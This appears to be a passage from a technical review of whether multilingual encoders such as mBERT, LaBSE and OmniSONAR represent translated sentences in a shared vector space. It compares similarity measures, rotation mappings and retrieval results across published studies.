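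English to German may be an unusually hard case. Tiyajamorn, Kajiwara and colleagues (2021), in *Language-Agnostic Representation from Multilingual Sentence Encoders for Cross-Lingual Similarity Estimation*, used centred mBERT vectors to predict human judgments of translation quality for five language pairs. The correlation was only 0.088 for English to German, but 0.430 for Nepali to English and 0.592 for Romanian to English. The English to German figure may be low because translations between well-resourced languages are nearly all good, which leaves little variation to predict. So mBERT's pooled vectors can capture more than keywords, but not reliably enough to detect the errors that matter in a good translation.

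### The interlingua dispute

Singh, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *BERT is Not an Interlingua and the Bias of Tokenization*, concluded that mBERT has no interlingua, meaning a representation of meaning that doesn't depend on any particular language. They used 15,000 examples from XNLI, a multilingual collection of entailment pairs, and added machine translations into 14 more languages. Each input contained both sentences of a pair, and they compared the [CLS] vectors for the same input in different languages. Similarity was highest near the input and fell steadily with depth until the final layer. From the sixth layer up, a tree built from the similarities looked much like linguists' family tree of languages. They inferred that mBERT increasingly separates languages as it processes a text, whereas an interlingua would require it to bring them together.

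Muller, Elazar and colleagues found nearly the opposite in *First Align, then Predict* (2021). They averaged the token vectors and used a different measure of similarity. Similarity between English and Russian rose to about 78% at the fifth layer and then declined. The other languages they tested showed the same pattern.

In *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs*, Del and Fishel (2021) tried to explain the contradiction. They ran mBERT on 10,000 translated examples for each of several language pairs and tested every combination of the two pooling methods and three similarity measures.

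All three measures compare two tables of vectors in which matching rows represent a sentence and its translation. Two of them, SVCCA and PWCCA, build on canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds a weighted sum of the English coordinates and a weighted sum of the French coordinates that correlate as strongly as possible across the sentences. It then finds another such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Averaging the correlations gives a score between 0 and 1. SVCCA first reduces each table to its strongest directions, so that minor ones can't influence the result. PWCCA, which Singh and colleagues used, keeps all the directions but weights each correlation by its estimated importance.

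Muller and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA). With X and Y as the two tables, each with its column means subtracted, the linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. In effect, CKA checks whether sentences that are similar to each other in English are also similar to each other in French.

| Pooling | PWCCA | SVCCA | CKA |
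|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | languages diverge with depth | converge | converge |
| Mean of tokens | converge, less clearly | converge | converge |

Only one of the six combinations reproduces Singh and colleagues' result. That count doesn't show which combination is right, so Del and Fishel also ran a direct test. For each English sentence, they looked for the closest of the 10,000 sentences in the other language. With [CLS], the closest sentence was almost never the translation in layers 0 to 4, where Singh and colleagues had found the languages most alike. With the mean, the closest sentence was the translation more often, by about 30 percentage points in the later layers.

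The [CLS] vector starts out the same for every sentence. Del and Fishel found that in the first five layers, cosines between [CLS] vectors were close to 1 whether or not the sentences were translations of each other. The vectors agree across languages in those layers because they contain so little information about the sentence. Much of what Singh and colleagues saw as divergence was probably the [CLS] vector gaining that information.

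A high CKA score does not show that the languages merge. CKA subtracts each language's mean before comparing them, and it ignores rotation. If every French vector were its English counterpart plus the same large offset, CKA would be exactly 1, although no French sentence would be near its translation. *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* reports CKA scores between separate models, each trained on a single language, that were only slightly lower than those between the languages of a bilingual model. Separately trained models have no common space, so CKA must be measuring whether the languages have the same internal arrangement.

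CKA doesn't always show convergence with depth either. In that study, the first few layers of models other than mBERT had the highest similarity, even with mean pooling. *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited* (2022) reports that CKA can fail to give a relevant measure of similarity across languages. It also finds the same pattern of alignment followed by prediction in other models, including larger ones.

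The nearest-neighbour tests are better evidence because they depend on where the sentences lie. Together with Del and Fishel's plots, they suggest that the first layers of mBERT keep the languages apart, the middle ones bring English, French and German together, and the last ones separate them again. Singh and colleagues were right that mBERT stores a lot about the language and its relatives, but it can still store meaning in a form that several languages share.

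Del and Fishel compared all 378 pairs of 28 languages using means and CKA. Most of the languages formed one group in the middle layers, but Hindi and Urdu were outside it, and Swahili and Thai possibly were too. This is consistent with the success Pires and colleagues had with Hindi and Urdu, since the two are closely related and could match each other well without either being close to English.

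### Cosine similarity across languages

Finding a translation only requires the correct sentence to score higher than the other candidates. STS also requires the cosines to rank partly similar pairs correctly, and raw mBERT does this badly. Reimers and Gurevych (2020) tested mBERT in *Making Monolingual Sentence Embeddings Multilingual using Knowledge Distillation*, using sentence pairs from the 2017 STS competition and adding translations into more languages. The table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100, for mean-pooled vectors. The second column is for mBERT fine-tuned on English entailment and similarity data.

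| Languages of the two sentences | Raw mBERT | mBERT after English training |
|---|---|---|
| English and English | 54.4 | 80.2 |
| Spanish and Spanish | 56.7 | 83.9 |
| Arabic and Arabic | 50.9 | 65.3 |
| **Average within a language** | **54.0** | **76.5** |
| English and Dutch | 35.6 | 54.1 |
| English and Italian | 34.0 | 54.3 |
| English and German | 33.9 | 62.2 |
| English and French | 33.0 | 57.8 |
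| English and Spanish | 21.5 | 45.4 |
| English and Arabic | 16.7 | 30.9 |
| English and Turkish | 16.0 | 23.9 |
| **Average across languages** | **27.2** | **46.9** |

Raw mBERT's average score on similarity tests halves when the two sentences are in different languages. It scores slightly higher on pairs of Spanish sentences than on pairs of English ones, but only 21.5 on pairs with one sentence in each language, so weakness in Spanish can't explain the drop. Encoders trained on translations do far better, with averages between 67 and 84.

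Tiyajamorn and colleagues used the [CLS] vector for the same task and got an average Pearson correlation of 0.058 across languages. With centred vectors, the average was 0.218. Removing the language component doesn't explain the whole gain, because scores also rose for pairs within a single language, from 0.283 to 0.410, and both sentences in such a pair have the same language component. Subtracting a mean also reduces anisotropy, and the centred vectors seem to have come from a different layer. Part of the apparent language barrier is therefore the general weakness of cosine similarity on frozen BERT.

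### How a task can transfer while translations stay apart

People often cite mBERT's success at cross-lingual transfer as proof of a shared space. In these experiments, researchers fine-tune mBERT on labelled data in one language and test it in another. Pires and colleagues trained it to find names in English text, and it scored an F1 of 69.7 on German, compared with 82.0 when trained on German. When they trained it to tag parts of speech in Urdu alone, it tagged 91% of Hindi words correctly, although the two languages use different scripts. When trained on English and tested on Japanese, it tagged only 49% correctly.

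Transfer doesn't require translations to be close together. For example, sentence vectors could have two coordinates, the first for whether a review is positive and the second for its language.

| Review | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | (1, 10) | (1, −10) |
| Negative | (−1, 10) | (−1, −10) |

A classifier trained on the English reviews has to use the first coordinate, because the second never varies in its training data. It will then classify every German review correctly too. But the cosine between a positive English review and a positive German one is −0.98, and the cosine between a positive and a negative English review is 0.98. Given a positive English review, a search by cosine would therefore rank negative English reviews above positive German ones.

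The second column of Reimers and Gurevych's results shows a milder version of this. Fine-tuning on English alone raised the score for Spanish pairs by 27 points, slightly more than it did for English pairs, so the ability to judge similarity carried over to Spanish. The score stays much lower when a Spanish sentence is paired with an English one, because their language components differ and don't cancel as they largely do between two Spanish sentences.

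The same training made mBERT worse at finding translations. Reimers and Gurevych also had it search for translated pairs in collections of 150,000 to 1.2 million sentences, of which only 2 to 3% had a translation. mBERT's F1 fell from 41.7 to 33.7, even though its similarity scores rose in every language. XLM-R's F1 rose from 11.6 to 47.6 after the same training, and they could not explain the difference.

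Muller and colleagues make the best case that alignment and transfer go together. Before fine-tuning mBERT to parse English sentences, they replaced the pretrained weights of two layers with random ones. Randomizing the two lowest layers lowered the parsing score by less than one point in English but by an average of 15.8 points in other languages. Randomizing the top two barely changed the English score and slightly raised the others. So transfer depends on what the lower layers learned in pretraining. Muller and colleagues also report that the task transferred better to languages with higher CKA similarity to the training language, with rank correlations of 0.76 for parsing, 0.75 for parts of speech and 0.47 for names. CKA ignores any constant offset, so these correlations are compatible with the two-coordinate example. A task can transfer if the languages have the same arrangement, even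 if they are in different locations.

More recent work also distinguishes cross-lingual alignment from transfer. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) studies encoders such as BERT and XLM-R, and notes that fine-tuning for a task can reduce alignment. *Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that effective transfer in language models relies on keeping the language clusters distinct.

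### Shared and separate parts in newer models

Models trained since mBERT also have a mixture of shared and language-specific representations. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) compares language models trained with different amounts of translated text, including Finnish and English. All of them developed shared representations, and adding translations did not notably change the number of neurons that responded to both languages. Neurons specific to one language were mostly in the first and last layers, with few or none in the middle. This supports the view that mBERT's common space did not result from something peculiar to its training data.

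A layer with few language-specific neurons can still hold a lot of information about language. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) measured how far translated sentences from the European Parliament lie from the mean of each language in Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. The sentences formed three clear clusters, one per language, in both layer 8 and layer 16. A language can slightly shift the activations of many neurons even if no neuron is specific to it, which may explain why the two studies give such different impressions of the middle layers.

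*Steering beyond Language* (2026) tests whether sentence embeddings place translations together when the models have had no further training for that purpose. For sentences in 18 languages, it compares the cosine between a sentence and its translation with the cosine between that sentence and an unrelated one in the same language. The unrelated sentence was closer in 36.2% of comparisons, which would never happen under strong alignment. On average, a translation was 85.6% as far away as the unrelated sentence.

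As a result, a search engine with documents in several languages can rank relevant documents in other languages below irrelevant ones in the language of the query. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *LANGSAE EDITING*, address this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each pooled embedding as a combination of a few active features out of many. They identify the features that respond to particular languages, switch them off and rebuild the embedding. Search results improved on every measure they used, most of all for languages with different scripts. *SHIFT* (2026) still uses subtraction of each language's mean as a baseline for three current multilingual encoders.

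That subtraction may have little to remove in at least one newer encoder. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) calculates mean embeddings for multilingual-e5-large-instruct, a model trained to produce text embeddings. The mean for 10,000 English sentences had a cosine similarity of 0.973 with the mean for 100,000 sentences in ten languages. Most of the constant component in that encoder's vectors is therefore common to all ten languages rather than specific to English.

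## Mapping one language's sentence space onto another's

If each language has its own space of sentence vectors, one could translate a sentence by mapping its vector from one space to another. Cheng and Callison-Burch built such a translator on BERT, and it worked moderately well on image captions. Their result is weak evidence about BERT's own spaces, because they trained nearly every part of the system on translations. Later experiments on frozen models found that different languages arrange sentences in partly similar ways. Encoders trained on translations place many languages in a single space.

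### Three meanings of a shared space

Let g be the vector of a German sentence and e the vector of its English translation. People who talk about a shared space may mean any of these:

- *A common space*: g ≈ e. The two vectors nearly coincide without any conversion.
- *The same shape*: Wg ≈ e, where W is one rotation for all sentences. The spaces point in different directions, but distances between German sentences match distances between their translations.
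- *A learnable connection*: f(g) ≈ e, where f is any function that a network can learn from examples.

The two spaces need to meet very few conditions for a learnable connection to exist. If every German sentence has its own vector, a suitable f exists whatever the shape of the German space, because one could in principle recover the sentence from its vector, translate it and encode the translation. The important questions are how simple f can be, how many examples it takes to learn, and whether it works on new sentences.

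A rotation is a much stricter test than a flexible network because it can't change the distances between sentences. Suppose "The dog is asleep" is closer to "The puppy is napping" than to "The bank is closed" in the English space, but the reverse is true of their translations in the German space. No rotation can make the two spaces match, but a flexible network could learn to move the bank sentence.

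### The BALM translator

BALM's translator has three parts. A BERT encoder turns a German caption into a mean-pooled vector of 768 numbers. A network with two layers of weights maps this to a second vector of the same size, which is meant to be the English vector. The decoder from the BALM autoencoder then turns that vector into an English caption. Cheng and Callison-Burch hoped that the encoder and decoder could learn from plentiful text in one language, leaving only the small network in the middle to learn from scarce translations.

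The translator scored 0.248 BLEU on the captions, against 0.35 for the best result the paper cites. For a caption from the training data, it produced "a brown dog is drinking water from his bowl", a good paraphrase of the reference, which has "out of a bowl". It did worse on the test caption "there is a young girl on her cellphone while skating", producing "a young girl, is walking at the cellphone", which omits the skating and isn't grammatical. Cheng and Callison-Burch suggest that the network in the middle may have overfitted.

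The "German" encoder was multilingual BERT, which already places many translations near each other. Cheng and Callison-Burch write that a purely German BERT "would function identically", but they didn't test one.

They also fine-tuned the encoder and the decoder on the translation pairs. The network between them has about 1.2 million weights, while the encoder has 110 million by their count. With so many trainable weights, the encoder could learn to turn German captions into the vectors the decoder needed, and the middle network might contribute almost nothing. The system would then be much like the single-vector translators of 2014, except that it starts from pretrained weights.

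The experiment therefore supports only the claim that a connection can be learned between spaces that changed during training. A better test would freeze a German and an English encoder, fit a map on some translation pairs, and count how often it maps a new German sentence to its translation. Other researchers have run similar tests.

### BERT models trained on different languages

Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, compared three BERT models, each pretrained on only one language: English, Chinese or French. All are the size of BERT-base. The researchers took 1,649 matching sentences from translations of *The Little Prince* and averaged the token vectors in each. With half of the sentences, they fitted a rotation from one language's vectors to another's by minimising

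‖XW − Y‖², with WᵀW = I

where matching rows of X and Y hold a sentence and its translation. They then rotated the other half and correlated the result with the true vectors, one coordinate at a time. As a baseline, they did the same with untrained BERT models.

The correlations exceeded the baseline by 0.054 in the first layer, 0.154 in the later middle layers and 0.116 in the last. English and French were generally more similar to each other than either was to Chinese. These BERT models shared no training text, so the similarity must come from the languages and what people write about in them.

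The similarity is small, though the experiment may understate it. A rotation in 768 dimensions has 294,528 free parameters, which is a lot to estimate from about 825 sentence pairs. But BERT received each sentence together with the preceding part of the story, so some of the similarity may come from the context. Zada and colleagues also point out that they used a single children's book, professionally translated to preserve its meaning.

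The same study used brain scans of 112 people who had listened to the book in their native language. For each listener, the researchers trained a model to predict brain activity from the vectors of that language's BERT. They then compared its predictions for a part of the story not used in training with the activity of people listening in the other two languages. The predictions still worked across languages, in nearly the same brain regions, though slightly less accurately. Accuracy dropped most clearly in areas that process speech sounds.

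This is good evidence that English, Chinese and French listeners respond similarly to the same story, and that BERT's vectors track part of that response. But it is not a second test of whether the BERT spaces have the same shape, because the researchers did not use French BERT when they compared English BERT's predictions with French listeners' activity.

*Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* is more useful on that point because it tests whether a rotation finds the right translation. It uses 10,000 translated sentences to fit the rotation to mean-pooled vectors from single-language BERT models. It describes the accuracy on new sentences as "surprisingly good", with the lower layers doing best. An expanded account, *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?* (2022), concludes that a simple rotation can align BERT's vectors for words and whole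 sentences.

### A larger test on newer models

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, did the experiment more thoroughly, but with GPT-type models instead of BERT. They used nine small language models, each trained on one language, and tested all 36 pairs. A check found at most 0.1% English in the non-English training text. For each pair, they fitted three kinds of map on about 4,000 translated sentences and tested them on about 1,000 others.

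| Map | Correct translation found (%) | Correct among training and test sentences (%) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.0 | 2.258 |
| Rotation | 88.7 | 77.5 | 0.689 |
| Any linear map plus a constant | 81.4 | 66.3 | 0.439 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 80.9 | 64.3 | 0.456 |

Before rotation, a sentence's vector was almost never closest to its translation's, so the models have no common space. Rotation usually made the translation's vector the closest. The last row shows the results for a network of the same kind as BALM's. The rotation found more translations than this network did, even though the network's vectors were closer to the targets on average. Zhou and colleagues think this is because a rotation preserves the angles between sentence vectors, which the search depends on. These figures are for the last layer; in the middle layers, the rotation found up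 to 98% of translations between English and French.

They also tested whether a second model could use the rotated vectors. The English model processed "The capital of France is", and the German model processed the same prompt in German about another country. They then replaced the German model's vectors for that country with the rotated English vectors for France and checked whether "Paris" became a more likely answer. Across five target languages, it did in 66 to 85% of cases, compared with 76 to 98% when the replacement vectors came from the same model and about half when they were random.

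The paper's score counts any rise in the probability of "Paris", however small, so describing this as flipping the prediction is too strong. The researchers also picked the starting layer separately for each target language, partly based on how well the rotation worked there. Even so, a rotation fitted only to whole sentences carried some information about individual countries into a model trained on another language.

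As with mBERT, names and topics may be enough to pick out a translation among 1,000 assorted sentences. The experiment shows that separately trained models arrange sentences in similar ways at that level of detail, but it doesn't test whether the arrangements still match for sentences that differ only in word order, such as "Lilly loves Imogen" and "Imogen loves Lilly".

### Matching two spaces without any pairs

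If two spaces have the same shape, we should be able to align them without knowing which sentences match. Suppose each space has three clusters of texts, about football, cooking and medicine, and the cosines between the cluster centres are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 in both spaces. Only one way of matching the clusters makes all three cosines agree, and that matching shows how to rotate one space onto the other.

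In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced vec2vec, a method that exploits this to translate vectors between encoders rather than languages. They trained it on one encoder's vectors for a million passages and another encoder's vectors for a million different passages. Part of the training makes translated vectors hard to distinguish from real ones. That alone might match football texts with cooking texts, so they also trained the method to bring a vector back to where it started when translated there and back, and to preserve the similarities between texts.

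Jha and colleagues mainly tested five text encoders. E5, GTE and Stella are fine-tuned versions of BERT, while GTR comes from T5 and Granite from RoBERTa. They also tried CLIP, which was trained partly on images, and one pair with a larger Qwen encoder. The table shows how often the translated vector was closer to the correct text's vector than to any other among 8,192 texts.

| Translation | Starting models | Vectors left unchanged (%) | vec2vec, Wikipedia text (%) | vec2vec, medical records (%) |
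|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to Stella | BERT, BERT | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GTE to E5 | BERT, BERT | 100 | 99 | 54 |
| GTE to GTR | BERT, T5 | 0 | 91 | 12 |
| Granite to GTR | RoBERTa, T5 | 0 | 99 | 60 |
| GTR to E5 | T5, BERT | 0 | 84 | 1 |
| Granite to CLIP | RoBERTa, CLIP | not applicable | 35 | not tested |

The three encoders that started from BERT needed no translation on the Wikipedia text, so fine-tuning must have left much of their common starting point intact. Translation between unrelated encoders worked very well on text like the training data, but much less well on medical records. The experiment doesn't include frozen BERT. All its encoders had further training to produce text embeddings, so the similar shapes of their embedding spaces may owe a lot to similar training goals.

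In this study, the cosines are weaker evidence of a good translation than the matches. Translating from Granite to GTE gave vectors with an average cosine of 0.87 to the correct ones, but a competing method reached 0.85 and found almost no correct matches. This suggests that GTE's vectors are crowded together, much as BERT's are.

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, says the original method takes a lot of computation and is unstable. Jha and colleagues had to train from several random starts and keep the best result. Much as in the cluster example, Dar's version groups each set of vectors into clusters, matches the clusters by their similarities, fits a rotation and then refines it. It reportedly does as well or better with 60,000 vectors instead of two million, and runs on an ordinary processor. A map this simple is better evidence that the shapes match, because a flexible network can fit one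 shape to another despite differences between them.

Neither study aligned separate languages. The closest result is in *Exact Permutation Recovery Under Unknown Scalar Affine Transformation* (2026), which matched English sentences to their French translations with about 96% accuracy without using any known pairs. But the French vectors came from a multilingual encoder by Reimers and Gurevych, whose multilingual method trains on translated sentences, so the two spaces probably didn't develop independently.

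### How much of the shape really matches

Jha and colleagues present vec2vec as support for a strong form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 conjecture that large neural networks converge on one representation of the world, whatever data they learn from. Several 2026 papers have challenged the evidence for the hypothesis.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that common similarity measures give high scores even to unrelated vectors. One such measure is CKA, which Muller and colleagues used on mBERT. For two unrelated sets of n evenly spread random vectors with d numbers each, the expected CKA score is roughly d/(n + d). With 768 numbers and 1,000 sentences, that is 0.43. Wider models therefore look more alike than they are. Searching many pairs of layers for the best score inflates the result further.

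To correct for this, they shuffle the pairs many times and measure how far the real score exceeds the shuffled ones. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall shape between image and text models disappeared. Items still had matching neighbours across the models, but the distances between those neighbours did not match.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, also find only coarse agreement between images and text, and stronger language models and richer captions did not make it finer. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) replies that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours to how the whole set of items is connected, but also finds much weaker agreement on distances.

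These papers mostly compare text with images, which is harder than comparing two languages. Zhou and colleagues' CKA scores averaged 0.78 for real translations and 0.17 for shuffled ones, included as a control, so the models' width can't explain the similarity. The sentence spaces of separately trained language models have roughly the same shape, and more so for related languages, with an average score of 0.82 for English and German but 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic.

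### Building a common space from translations

The most reliable way to get a common space is to train encoders to produce one. Schwenk and Douze (2017) did this before BERT in *Learning Joint Multilingual Sentence Representations with Neural Machine Translation*, using United Nations documents in English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. Each language had its own recurrent encoder, which turned a sentence into a vector of 1,024 numbers. Decoders had to produce the translations in the other five languages from that vector alone. Each decoder received vectors from several encoders, so training pushed the encoders to represent sentences in compatible ways.

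They then searched 4,000 sentences in one language for the translation of a sentence in another. The search failed 1.2% of the time on average, and the error rate for Chinese was about the same as for the other languages. The error rate was 7.7% on 1.46 million sentences from the European Parliament in three of the languages.

The agreement depends on how training combines the languages. In one variant, Schwenk and Douze always gave the system the same sentence in three languages and averaged the three vectors before decoding. The error rate rose from about 1% to 67.9%. Only the average had to be informative, so no encoder had to produce a good vector by itself.

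LASER, a later encoder that Schwenk built with Mikel Artetxe, also learned by translating. *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* cites an accuracy of over 95% for LASER after training on millions of translated sentences. LaBSE (Language-agnostic BERT Sentence Embedding), which has no decoder, is trained to raise the cosine between a sentence and its translation relative to other sentences, much as SimCSE does with two copies of the same sentence.

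*Omnilingual SONAR* (Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its encoder, OmniSONAR, starts from a language model with about a billion parameters and first learns to translate between 200 languages. It then learns to compress each sentence into a vector of 1,024 numbers, from which a decoder produces the translation. Further training moves this vector away from those of English sentences that are almost correct translations. Finally, a copy of the encoder learns to give matching vectors to sentences in more than 4,200 language varieties.

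The table shows how often a search for the English translation failed, in percent. The harder search adds misleading English sentences to the candidates.

| Encoder | 80 languages | 80 languages, harder | 201 languages | 201 languages, harder | Bible, 1,560 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding, 0.6 billion parameters | 13.3 | 60.4 | 27.0 | 71.1 | 85.4 |
| LaBSE | 1.1 | 16.6 | 10.2 | 36.3 | 80.3 |
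| SONAR, the predecessor | 0.2 | 9.9 | 1.4 | 15.3 | 68.7 |
| OmniSONAR | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 6.1 | 3.9 |

The 80 languages are those that all the translation-trained encoders cover, so the first two columns give the fairest comparison. The Bible result is remarkable but may depend on the kind of text. On two other collections, with 177 and 38 languages, OmniSONAR's error rates were 16.4% and 22.3%.

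Shorter training runs show that the common space comes from training on translations. With the original language model as the encoder, the ordinary search over the 200 or so languages failed 94.6% of the time. Training the encoder to translate reduced this to 7.7%, and training it by comparing translations directly reduced it to 0.7%. Adding the decoder hardly changed the ordinary search but cut errors on the harder one from 16.2% to 9.0%. Having to write out the whole translation apparently makes the encoder keep details it could otherwise drop.

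OmniSONAR also succeeds at translating through one vector, which BALM attempted. On a quality measure based on shared characters and words, it scored 55.4 for translation into English from about 200 languages, compared with 55.8 for NLLB-3B, a dedicated translation model that isn't limited to one vector per sentence. A single vector can therefore hold enough of an ordinary sentence to translate it well, if the encoder is much larger than BERT and trained for the purpose.

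All these searches compare candidates from only one language, so they show weak alignment but not that g and e coincide. In one of Schwenk and Douze's examples, the cosine between an English sentence and its French translation was only 0.74, although no other French sentence was closer.

### Whether "thought" is the right word

Translations usually share more than meaning, although Schwenk and Douze, who call their vectors a kind of "continuous space interlingua", argue that meaning is all a sentence has in common across languages. Translations tend to keep the same names, level of formality and order of information, and translators often keep a passive sentence passive. Training an encoder on translations therefore does little to bring together its vectors for "Lilly loves Imogen" and "Imogen is loved by Lilly", even though the two sentences arguably express one thought.

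Translation can also lose differences in meaning. German distinguishes "Kommst du?" from the formal "Kommen Sie?", while English uses "Are you coming?" for both. When OmniSONAR learns to compress each sentence into one vector, its training pairs all have English on one side. This rewards it for giving the two German questions the same vector, so its space may better preserve the distinctions that English makes.

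OmniSONAR's scores on other tasks fit this narrower description. It scored 69.0 on detecting duplicates and similar relations between sentences, while three general-purpose encoders scored between 73.5 and 78.6. Janeiro and colleagues explain that they trained it only on translations, and that its cosine similarities reflect only that training.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to a more generous reading. The researchers trained small language models on up to five languages and found that the middle layers relied on many of the same features for all of them, even when the training data contained no English. They could also replace one output language with another by changing a few features in the final layers. So those models partly separate what to say from which language to say it in.

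Janeiro and colleagues also trained a language model called Spectrum to work with OmniSONAR's vectors, using only English text. It could handle other languages without further training, and scored 61% on a multilingual reading test. The vectors must therefore contain information that a model can use to answer questions, in a form that carries over between languages. But Spectrum had to learn how to extract the answers. An encoder can produce perfectly translatable vectors for "Every bird can fly" and "Penguins are birds that cannot fly" even if nothing in its training requires it to represent the conflict between them.
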